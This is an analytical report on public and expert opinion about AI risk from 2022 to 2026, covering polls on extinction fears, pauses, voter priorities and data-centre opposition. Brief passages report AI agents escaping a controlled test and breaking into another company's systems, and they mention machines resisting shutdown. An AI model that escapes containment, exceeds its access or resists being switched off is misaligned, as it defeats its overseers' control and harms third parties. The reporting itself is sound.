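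Some of the 17% who called the destruction of humanity "almost certain" probably didn't mean it. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports the same figure for people who voted for Donald Trump and for Kamala Harris in 2024, although Harris voters were much more likely to choose "significant." Anyone who seriously expected AI to destroy humanity would have reason to name it as one of the country's problems, but when a pollster asked about those problems a few weeks later, almost nobody did. Some people may have chosen "almost certain" to express dislike of AI or its makers.

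The polls also produced different results on whether Americans want AI development to stop. In the CBS poll, very few wanted to stop it completely, because most thought the United States needed AI to compete and had to develop it faster than China. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. When Politico described today's AI as "good enough" and asked whether companies should pause or carry on, 48% wanted a pause and 31% did not. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought a slowdown would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing. These polls can be cited accurately for or against a pause, but in all of them, more people would like AI companies to slow down than would not.

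The share of people who say AI is harmful depends just as much on the answers they can choose from. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, 11% said the impact was positive, and the other half were unsure or did not answer. When Quinnipiac asked a week later whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, 53% expected more harm, 34% expected more good, and 13% gave no opinion. The first question was about society now and the second was about respondents' own lives, but the large undecided group in the first poll suggests that many people in the second chose an answer on the spot.

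Most of the evidence suggests that Americans were already uneasy about AI before the warnings of September. Quinnipiac's results on harm and good had hardly changed since March. The Reuters/Ipsos figure of 39% was three points higher than in August, a change within the poll's margin of error. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share who thought so at 63% in February, and AP-NORC put it at 64% in September. Pew also recorded 16% as "not sure." Among people who gave an opinion, about 75% said "too quickly" in February and 65% said "too fast" in September. Different pollsters asked these questions, so the figures don't prove a decline, but they offer little sign of a surge. The clearest increase is in liberals' fear of extinction, but YouGov's two figures are three years apart, so the increase may have come before September.

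### Third on one list, eleventh on another

In October 2026, before the November 3 congressional elections, pollsters asked American voters what mattered to them. The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,403 registered voters to name the country's most important problem in their own words. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) asked voters to rate a list of 16 issues. AP-NORC and Gallup also used lists, and their results appear in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) and UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*. An earlier Chapman University survey, described in Stoxos' *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* (2026), asked 1,221 adults about their fears in general.

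| Survey | What people had to say about each item | Top answer | AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chapman, April 7–21 | That they were afraid or very afraid of it | Corrupt officials, 61% | Harm to politics, 52% (3rd); harm to the economy, 50% (7th) |
| Pew, published October 8 | That it was very important to their vote | The economy, 84% | 44% (11th of 16) |
| AP-NORC, October 8–12 | That it was among the most important issues for their vote | The economy, 85% | 35% |
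| Gallup, October 1–19 | That it was extremely important to their vote | The economy and healthcare, 50% each | Building data centers, 30% |
| Economist/YouGov, October 10–12 | Nothing suggested; open question | Inflation, 22% | Not listed; all "other" answers, 2% |

AI therefore ranks third, eleventh or not at all, depending on the survey. Chapman's high ranking is the least informative. Only about two points separated third place from seventh, with a margin of error of almost four, and the questions about these fears were new. The survey also asked what people were afraid of, which measures concern more than salience.

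The open-ended question is the strictest test. The pollsters sorted the answers into 17 named categories, and AI was not among them. Voters who said that AI was taking jobs may have ended up under "the economy," but otherwise no more than about 2% can have named AI. In the fall of 1945, 2% of Americans named control of the atomic bomb. As with climate change, the other 98% may still have cared about AI, but they put concerns such as the price of food or the war with Iran first.

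Gallup's figure is narrower because it covers the construction of data centers, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs. This topic came one point above climate change, which was last of 11. Like a steam boiler, a data center is a local hazard, and the people nearby can object to its noise and its effect on their electricity bills. In the Quinnipiac poll, 72% opposed building one in their community. Pew found that 61% of voters disliked political leaders who supported data centers near them, while 8% liked them. Even among supporters of Republican candidates, 44% disliked such leaders and 14% liked them. A candidate could win votes by opposing local data centers without discussing what AI will do to work or government.

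Democrats cared more than Republicans about AI as an election issue, by 54% to 34% in Pew's survey. Part of this 20-point difference may have little to do with AI, because supporters of Democratic candidates rated 12 of the 16 issues higher than Republicans did. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, notes the same tendency in Gallup's poll. The difference was 51 points for environment and climate policy.

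Senior congressional staff had expected AI to rank low among voters' concerns. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them to name the three issues that would matter most to voters, and 6% included AI or data centers, compared with 93% for inflation and the cost of living. They could cite the October polls as confirmation. National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war* reports another AP-NORC finding, that about four in ten voters wanted Congress to give high priority to laws regulating AI, compared with about eight in ten for living costs.

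This makes the very high support for regulation look less impressive. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed AI development. But in the early 1980s, 77% supported a mutual nuclear freeze, and few of them based their vote on it. Legislators risk little by going against a large majority when those voters are focused on other issues.

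### Age and country

Young Americans have turned against AI faster than older Americans. According to Gallup (2026), 47% of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36% in 2025 and 27% in 2024. Familiarity with AI and negative views of it increased together in every age group. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were also more concerned about the speed of AI than people over 60.

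In Russia, older people are more afraid. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports a survey of 1,800 adults, conducted November 3–6, 2026, on whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. Of those surveyed, 18% thought the fears definitely justified, 41% probably justified, and 31% exaggerated. (The newspaper gives the share who thought them justified as "more than 60%", but its figures add up to 59%.) Among Russians under 30, 49% thought the fears justified, compared with 68% of those over 60. The two countries' results could both be true of the same generation, since young people may have more reason to worry about their first job than about losing control of machines.

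Britons were also becoming more worried, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, from September 2026. The broadest comparison of countries is from spring 2025, when Pew asked its question about concern and excitement in 25 countries. A median of 34% were more concerned than excited, with shares ranging from 16% in South Korea to 50% in the United States and Italy. A median of 81% had heard at least a little about AI, but 14% had heard nothing, so results vary between countries even on the first test.

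Pew's survey did not include China, but in 2024 the polling company Ipsos asked people in 32 countries, including China, whether products and services that use AI had more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83% agreed, the highest share in the survey, compared with 39% in the United States. The gap is large enough to be real, but its size is doubtful. Ipsos interviews people online, and its Chinese sample is more urban, educated and prosperous than the population. People living under an authoritarian government that promotes AI may also hesitate to criticize it. The question also did not measure fear of extinction or job loss, and people who find AI products useful can still worry about where the technology is going.

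Wealth alone can't explain these differences, because South Korea is rich and already uses a great deal of advanced technology. The figures fit several other explanations. Asians may trust technology more than Westerners do, or people may judge AI by whether earlier technologies made their own families richer, or by whether they trust the companies and officials in charge of it. That trust is low in the United States, where Quinnipiac found that 74% of people had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

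### Are specialists more worried than the public?

The best comparison of the public and AI specialists suggests that the public is more worried about AI, as it was about nuclear power and GM food. The warnings that came out of AI companies in September 2026 suggest instead that insiders are alarmed and the public is not yet as worried, as happened with climate change.

Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October, asking them many of the same questions.

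| Opinion | Public | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| More excited than concerned | 11% | 47% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
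| Highly concerned about bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% |
| Government regulation will not go far enough | 58% | 56% |

To find its experts, Pew invited US-based authors and speakers from 21 AI conferences held in 2023 and 2024, which covered business, health and ethics as well as technical research. That definition is reasonable, but most of these people had chosen to spend their careers on AI, and many earned their living from it. The disagreement was especially wide on employment, and knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone an authority on that subject. Pew's method would have counted an economist who had never attended an AI conference as a member of the public.

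The experts also differed among themselves. About six in ten of the men expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with little more than a third of the women. Sixty percent of those at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. A single average for "the experts" hides these differences, as with the League members and the Active Club in the 1970s. The survey is two years old, and the same experts might answer differently now that the systems are much more capable and some of the people who build them have called for a slowdown.

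### Worried about what?

Whether specialists feel concerned or excited about AI is a poor guide to how likely they think extinction is, because the same person can feel both. In the fall of 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues ran a third survey, of 2,778 AI researchers who had published at six leading venues. About 68% thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5% or more. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

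A researcher who tells Pew that he is more excited than concerned may therefore believe that his work has a one-in-twenty chance of ending humanity. Many members of the public who say they are concerned have no such probability in mind, and may be thinking of a job, a child who talks to a chatbot, or a data center down the road. The polls show that the public is more worried about AI than specialists are, but not that it thinks extinction more likely, since nobody knows what probability people attach to a "moderate" risk or to being "somewhat concerned."

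The public and specialists share some worries. The experts Pew surveyed were as concerned as the public about false information and bias. In Grace's survey, the researchers' most common worry was that AI would make it easy to spread false information, and 86% were at least substantially concerned about this. The two groups differ more on jobs and personal relationships. Pew found that 57% of the public, compared with 37% of experts, were highly concerned that AI would reduce connection between people.

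Americans are also more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity (52% in a Quinnipiac poll) than about AI agents acting on their own (33%). CBS found the same order. But some of the best-known warnings from specialists are about AI acting on its own. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, cited in the Straits Times article, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. A law against misuse would satisfy many worried voters but do little about systems that pursue their own goals.

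The kind of worry also varies by party. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* cites an AP poll from September in which about two-thirds of Democrats and about four in ten Republicans were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment. The share of Democrats was up from about half in 2025. Part of the growth in Democrats' concern about AI may therefore be concern about electricity and water.

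The public is more united than researchers on how fast AI should progress. Grace asked researchers what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most hopeful about humanity's future. About 35% wanted it slower than it was, 38% wanted it faster, and the rest were content with the current rate. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, four times as many Americans thought a slowdown would be good as thought it would be bad. The researchers answered three years earlier, when AI was far less capable, so the difference may be smaller now.

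### What each side knows

The public and the specialists also disagree about what AI can do. The researchers in Grace's survey gave unaided machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years sooner than in the 2022 survey. Americans surveyed in 2018 had expected a somewhat easier milestone even earlier, but many of them were probably guessing. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked more specific questions of over 300 computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the industry, and compared their forecasts with those of a sample of the public. The specialists expected much faster progress than the public did, but much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did, so how far the public is behind depends on which specialists one asks.

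Part of the gap between the public and experts comes from different ideas of what counts as AI. In the 2024 surveys, 27% of the public thought they interacted with AI at least several times a day, while 79% of the experts thought Americans did. The experts were guessing but were probably closer to the truth, because maps, news feeds and spam filters use AI, though most people don't realize it. Someone whose idea of AI comes from one free chatbot may likewise be unaware of systems that work for hours without supervision.

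Specialists have gaps in their knowledge too. In a study published in 2025, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence," the usual name for Bostrom's point about why machines might seek resources and resist being switched off. The sample is small, but it shows that someone can be an expert on building AI without being familiar with the argument about its dangers.

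The Chapman survey gives only weak support to the deficit model, which holds that the public would be calmer if it knew more. In the survey, 46% of people who used AI at least weekly feared that it would harm politics, compared with 55% of people who never used it. The difference is small and may exist because people who like a technology are more likely to use it, as the nanotechnology studies found. Over time, greater familiarity has so far gone together with more suspicion, above all among people under 30. Use has grown quickly, yet Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that more adults, including younger ones, expected AI to have a negative than a positive effect on them and on society.

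## What has moved opinion on AI, and whether a norm has formed, 2022–2026

Use of AI and unease about it grew together after ChatGPT's release, which leaves open what caused the unease. Several prominent warnings appeared in the same years, and most are dated, so one can check whether opinion changed soon afterward. It is harder to find out whether people who worry about AI expect anything of one another.

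### ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, but the release seems to have had little immediate effect on concern about AI. In a Pew survey on December 12–18, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI was only one point higher than a year earlier. By Pew's next survey, which ended on August 6, 2023, the share had risen by 14 points, and it has stayed at about that level since (Pew Research Center, 2026).

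Most of the change in American opinion happened in less than eight months. During that time, millions of people tried ChatGPT, OpenAI released the more capable GPT-4, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google and warned about the technology, and two organizations published statements about its dangers. Pew's surveys can't separate the effects of these events.

A Swiss study, *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025), has the same difficulty. It surveyed about 1,500 adults in early 2022 and another 1,500 in the summer of 2023 on whether AI should take part in various decisions. The share who found it "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and the share who wanted people alone to decide rose from 18% to 26%. Acceptance fell significantly in four of the seven situations surveyed. The change in Switzerland makes a purely American explanation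 unlikely, but the proportion of Swiss news articles that mentioned AI had tripled, so people may have been reacting to the news, the chatbots or both.

*Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (2023) found that interest in AI rose sharply after ChatGPT's release without a significant shift in overall sentiment, and that most posts about the new tools were positive. People who post about technology are not typical of the public, but the result fits Pew's December figure. People seem to have become curious first and concerned some months later. In an early YouGov poll, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Using AI may have made the warnings easier to believe, or people who already followed the subject may have tried the tools first.

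In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that the world should give the risk of extinction from AI the same kind of priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

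On April 3, 2023, soon after the letter, YouGov asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race (YouGov 2023). It repeated the question in November (YouGov 2023) and later reported two more results (YouGov 2025). MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives a result on the same subject from late 2024.

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned | Most recent prominent warning |
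| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2023 | 46% | The pause letter, about two weeks earlier |
| November 2023 | 43% | The extinction statement, six months earlier |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | None comparable |
| March 2025 | 37% | None comparable |
| June 2025 | 43% | *AI 2027*, in April |

Nobody had polled people about extinction just before the pause letter, so the letter's effect on that concern is unknown. The extinction statement came between the first two polls, and concern was slightly lower in the second, so any fear the statement caused had gone within six months. By late 2024 concern about extinction was ten points lower than in the first poll, while Pew's measure of concern about AI in daily life had hardly changed.

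In a July 2023 poll of American voters, 70% agreed with the sentence. Rethink Priorities, a research organization that studied why others disagreed, noted that some may have objected only to the comparison with nuclear war and pandemics while still thinking AI very dangerous.

### The books and the statement of 2025

*AI 2027*, published online in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, described month by month how AI might escape control within a few years. In September Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the critical essay *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) points out that both works rest on Good and Bostrom's chain of reasoning, from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment. In October the Future of Life Institute published another statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence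 until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it.

Concern about extinction rose six points between March and June 2025, barely more than chance would produce in samples of this size. *AI 2027* appeared in between, but it probably wasn't the main cause. The share of Americans who expected AI to affect society badly had already risen from 34% in December to 40% in March, before *AI 2027* was published, and reached 47% in June.

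That spring Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. YouGov's June poll shows no sign that this frightened American workers. In that poll, 35% worried about losing their job or some of their hours, the same as in 2023, and only 31% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry, down from 48% the previous August. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that nearly six in ten people in Britain agreed with the prediction when researchers put it to them a year later. People can agree with a forecast in a survey even if they hadn't heard it before, or if it hadn't changed their minds when they first heard it.

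The book and the October statement had no visible effect on national opinion either. A few weeks after the statement, YouGov asked 51,993 Americans about their hopes and fears in a survey for Anthropic. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* reports that 64% feared job losses and 56% feared that people would lose the ability to think for themselves. Fear of a rogue AI destroying civilization came last, at 27%. Anthropic had no earlier survey for comparison, so that fear may have risen. But Pew's measure of concern rose only from 50% to 52% between June 2025 and June 2026.

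Adults under 30 are the exception. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39% in 2024 to 47% in 2025 and 55% in 2026. A rise of eight points a year looks more like a response to a worsening situation than to a book. Jobs are the obvious candidate for the cause, because the share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce employment rose from 61% to 73% in two years. But that expectation also rose by eight points among people aged 30 to 49, and their overall concern rose by only four. Perhaps the prospect of fewer jobs matters more to people still looking for their first.

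### Escaped agents and a resignation, 2026

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, which act on a computer without step-by-step instructions, had escaped from a controlled test and broken into another company's systems. According to The Straits Times, neither company knew at first. The incident was a small example of what Norbert Wiener had warned about in 1960, that a machine might finish doing something unwanted before its operators noticed.

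The break-in was a weak focusing event for the public, though, because nobody died and television had nothing to film. Americans' views of AI's effect on society hardly changed between August and late September. People in the industry took the break-in more seriously. In July several of them, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." According to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, the signers said society might need the option of buying time, but that competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone.

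On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "gambling with our lives." Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger kept his job. Both men distinguished the present from the near future. Coxon told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

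Within days, Amodei called for slower development, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman agreed that the industry should moderate its pace. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because of safety questions, according to Kommersant's *Politico*. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said that if the people developing the technology were clear about the danger, politicians should be too.

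The news reached people, with 69% of Americans in the Reuters/Ipsos poll saying they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown. It is much less clear that it changed their minds, since answers to the repeated questions moved little. *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, published by Digi24, describes panic spreading from Silicon Valley across the West, based on a Politico poll in six countries where between 45% and 51% of adults favored a pause. But Politico asked only after the warnings, so its poll can't show that anything spread. Support for a pause in Canada and Germany may have been just as high in August.

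### An evening at Harvard

Polls can show that opinion stayed flat after a warning, but most of the people polled will have seen the warning only as a headline. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of an audience before and after it heard the whole argument, when Soares presented his book at Harvard on March 11, 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

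About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. Those 89 estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power if companies developed it largely unimpeded, choosing from seven ranges. Their average estimate, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| Familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
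| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | –4 points |

Most people (61%) did not change their estimates. Before the talk, the groups gave similar estimates, but afterward newcomers gave higher ones than people who knew the subject well. The newcomers had either learned something the others already knew, or heard one persuasive speaker and not yet met the best objections. The results for the "experts" can't show which explanation is right, because their average decline comes from two people.

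The audience was also unrepresentative of the country. People who attend an evening talk on a book with that title are already interested, and 93% of them agreed beforehand that the risk should be a global priority. In Katja Grace's 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%. The study had no comparison group, the speaker was one of the two researchers, and people answered the second survey minutes after hearing him. The study does show that a long conversation can change interested people's views by an amount no national poll has linked to a headline, but not whether they still held those views in April or did anything about them.

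### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" because AI was already doing harm. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, cites it as one of several attempts to push the subject aside. The editorial implied that fear of a future catastrophe makes people care less about biased decisions, false information and lost jobs today, a claim that researchers could test.

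*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, all on one topic: AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. The table compares people who read about existential risks with the control group. A dash means the published article does not report that rating for that experiment.

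| What participants rated | First experiment | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | –0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

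The headlines raised belief in existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The effect was less certain when participants used a ten-point scale. The only result that suggests distraction, the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, did not reappear in the larger third experiment. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

This is convincing evidence that people can hold both worries, but participants rated each on its own scale, so they never had to choose between them. Legislatures and research funders do have to choose, because an hour or a dollar spent on one danger is not available for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the experiments as evidence about individuals but notes that they don't show what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

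Researchers know less about which warnings work best. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that campaigners should talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, since warnings of extinction had not produced lasting action. They argue that people avoid thinking about death and cannot connect extinction to their own lives. Several of them work for campaigning organizations, which gives them practical knowledge of the problem but also a stake in the answer. A message that gets people to act on mental health may not get them to act on superintelligence.

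Severin Field compared arguments in his survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He randomly gave each expert one of four texts: Stuart Russell's summary of the alignment problem, Bill Joy's essay from 2000, a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that did not mention extinction. The texts differ in author, argument and style, so any difference in the experts' responses could come from any of the three. Only about 28 experts read each text, too few to detect anything but a large difference.

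### Whose interests do the warnings serve?

When the head of an AI company says his product might kill everyone, many people suspect he is promoting it. Critics such as Alex Hanna and Emily Bender have argued that talk of extinction benefits technology companies because it attracts investors by making the technology seem very powerful, and because legislators focused on future superintelligence may neglect the harm that companies are doing now. Another version of the argument is that big companies want strict rules because smaller rivals could not afford to follow them.

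*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) challenges the first version by asking in turn whether investment rose, whether the warnings caused the rise, and whether more investment would distract anyone from present harms. Investment did rise, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money, and the faster development that followed made people more worried.

Coxon replied in an interview with Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees had to stay for six before they owned any of their shares, so he gained nothing by raising the company's value (reported in Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*). He also said that executives sounded calmer in the press than in private, the opposite of what one would expect from a marketing campaign.

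His sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't prove that his former employers were. A leading AI company can sincerely fear where the technology is heading and still prefer a slowdown that keeps its rivals behind it. Kommersant notes that an agreement among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to slow down together might look like collusion under American antitrust law. The industry's political spending is another reason for doubt. The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* reported in March 2026 that Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the investor Marc Andreessen had put tens of millions of dollars into electing candidates friendly to AI and lobbying for light regulation. Six months later Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was calling for a slower pace. People can judge such warnings partly by what the speakers give up, so Coxon's resignation and Altman's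 postponed share sale count for more than a blog post. But motives can't settle whether the danger is real, since a self-interested person may also be right.

The suspicion matters for shared awareness because the public depends on insiders for information about AI. In Anthropic's own survey, only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make the right decisions about the technology. That distrust could lead people to dismiss the companies' warnings, or to find them more alarming because the people issuing them are also in charge of the technology.

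### Do people know that others are worried?

No national survey seems to have asked Americans how many of their fellow citizens worry about AI, as Sparkman and colleagues did for climate change, so nobody can say whether pluralistic ignorance exists here. As a rough prediction, if the rule that fitted people's guesses about climate donations also holds for AI, Americans would guess that 39% of the country is more concerned than excited about AI, when the true figure is 52%. They would guess that 46% are concerned about human survival, when 73% told Quinnipiac they were. In both cases, worried people would wrongly think they were in a minority.

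The events of September may have corrected some of this. Coxon's post drew more than 125 million views, and the site shows every reader the view count. That makes the post closer to Chwe's village loudspeaker than to a message each person reads alone, although the count includes repeat visits and readers worldwide. Newspapers then repeatedly printed polls in which most Americans said they were afraid. Common Dreams describes a forum in Washington that month where the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon both argued for stronger action on AI. Someone who saw both on one program could infer that people on the other side were worried too.

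### Rules at work, at school and in church

Even if people knew that others worry about AI, that alone would not settle what to do about it, though many have acted on their own. *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (King's College London, 2026) reports that 42% of people in a British study deliberately limit how much AI they use. They do so largely for privacy and security, so in Bicchieri's terms this is mostly a habit, like locking a door, rather than a social norm. Something similar may be true at work. In Anthropic's survey, nearly half of Americans wanted no AI in their own jobs, even for the tasks they thought it did best, but the survey doesn't show whether they expected their colleagues to refuse it too.

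Some occupations have gone further and written rules. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023, and their contract now bars studios from requiring writers to use AI and makes studios disclose any AI-generated material they give writers. A writer acting alone who refused to use AI might have lost work to one who agreed, so the union gave its members the same protection against competitors that the ten-hours law gave mill owners. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The next year the American Bar Association issued guidance reminding lawyers of their duty to understand such tools and check their output.

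These are real norms, with clear rules and penalties, but they govern the use of a tool. A lawyer can check every citation without having an opinion about how AI will change society. Schools have had more trouble settling on a rule. New York City blocked ChatGPT on its school networks in January 2023 and reversed the decision four months later. By March 2026, nearly two-thirds of Americans thought AI would make education worse.

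The clearest attempt to treat AI as a transition came from the Catholic Church. In May 2025, Pope Leo XIV told his cardinals that he had taken the name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the first great industrial revolution, and that the Church now faced another one in AI. It is not known how many of the world's about 1.4 billion Catholics have heard the subject raised in their own parish.

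### Data centers and the midterms

Opposition to data centers looks more like shared conduct than anything else ordinary people do about AI. Residents can see who came to the planning meeting and who put up a sign, and each arrival makes it easier for a more hesitant neighbor to join, as in Granovetter's crowd. The opposition has grown without a general turn against AI. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans against a data center in their own community rose from 65% in March 2026 to 72% in September, while the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives hardly changed.

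The reasons people give for opposing data centers are mostly local. In March they mentioned electricity costs, water and noise. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* describes opposition to data centers and fear of extinction as two separate channels of hostility to the same industry. That seems right, and it means a company could calm much of the opposition to data centers by paying for its own power plant. But the two may be connected, because a resident who distrusts AI and can't do anything about superintelligence can at least vote against a data center.

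Data centers were also the easiest part of AI to campaign on in the November elections, and extinction was the hardest. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 voters in which 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct and 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Only about 2% of voters did both, or roughly one in thirteen of those who thought extinction likely. That group was therefore hardly more likely than voters in general to treat AI as a political priority. "Don't care" may be too harsh, though. In 1946 Americans explained that they did not worry about the atomic bomb because worrying would change nothing, and a voter whose candidates all ignore superintelligence could say the same.

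AI's effect on the November 3 vote is hard to establish, because few voters ranked it as their top issue and candidates who opposed data centers also had positions on prices and healthcare. The money that Brockman and Andreessen spent could still influence Congress. If members believe they will lose their seats for opposing the industry, they will avoid opposing it, whether or not they are right.

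### A lasting norm or a passing surge?

One argument that a lasting norm has formed is that concern did not fade after 2023. Downs expected the public to lose interest once it learned what a solution would cost, but Pew's figure for concern is the same as it was three years ago, and the youngest adults have become much more concerned since 2024. Unions and professional bodies have written rules that will outlast the news coverage, as the agencies founded around the first Earth Day did. Concern also still crosses party lines on some issues. About 60% of voters, regardless of party, support limits on new data centers. Gallup found that Republicans were more likely than other Americans to trust businesses to use AI responsibly, but their trust fell the most, from 41% to 35% in a year.

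The opposite case is that concern about AI in general is steady but concern about catastrophe comes and goes, as the fall from 46% to 36% by the end of 2024 suggests. Opinion has also begun to divide along political lines. In an October 2025 study, Clearer Thinking found that politics had no significant effect on how worried people were about AI overall. Early in 2026, YouGov found Democrats nine points more likely than Republicans to fear that some technology would end the human race. By September, liberals were 17 points more likely than conservatives to fear that AI would do so. The questions differ, so the gap may not have grown that fast, but it existed before Coxon resigned.

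Politicians have since given voters clearer cues. Sanders proposed a bill to ban developing artificial superintelligence, and Trump rejected the idea because he wanted America to lead the race. On climate change, leaders disagreed before voters became most divided. The Blaze reports that 58% of Kamala Harris's voters wanted a pause in AI development, compared with 44% of Trump's. But even among Trump's voters, slightly more wanted a pause than wanted development to continue, so most Republicans had not simply adopted his position.

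Each reading is probably right about a different part of the subject. The rules about using AI at work are likely to last because institutions enforce them with penalties, and so is opposition to data centers, because the opponents are neighbors who can see one another act. Fear of losing control of AI has neither kind of support. Nobody has told people with this fear what to do beyond supporting a pause that only companies and governments can carry out, and they have little way of knowing how many others would act with them.
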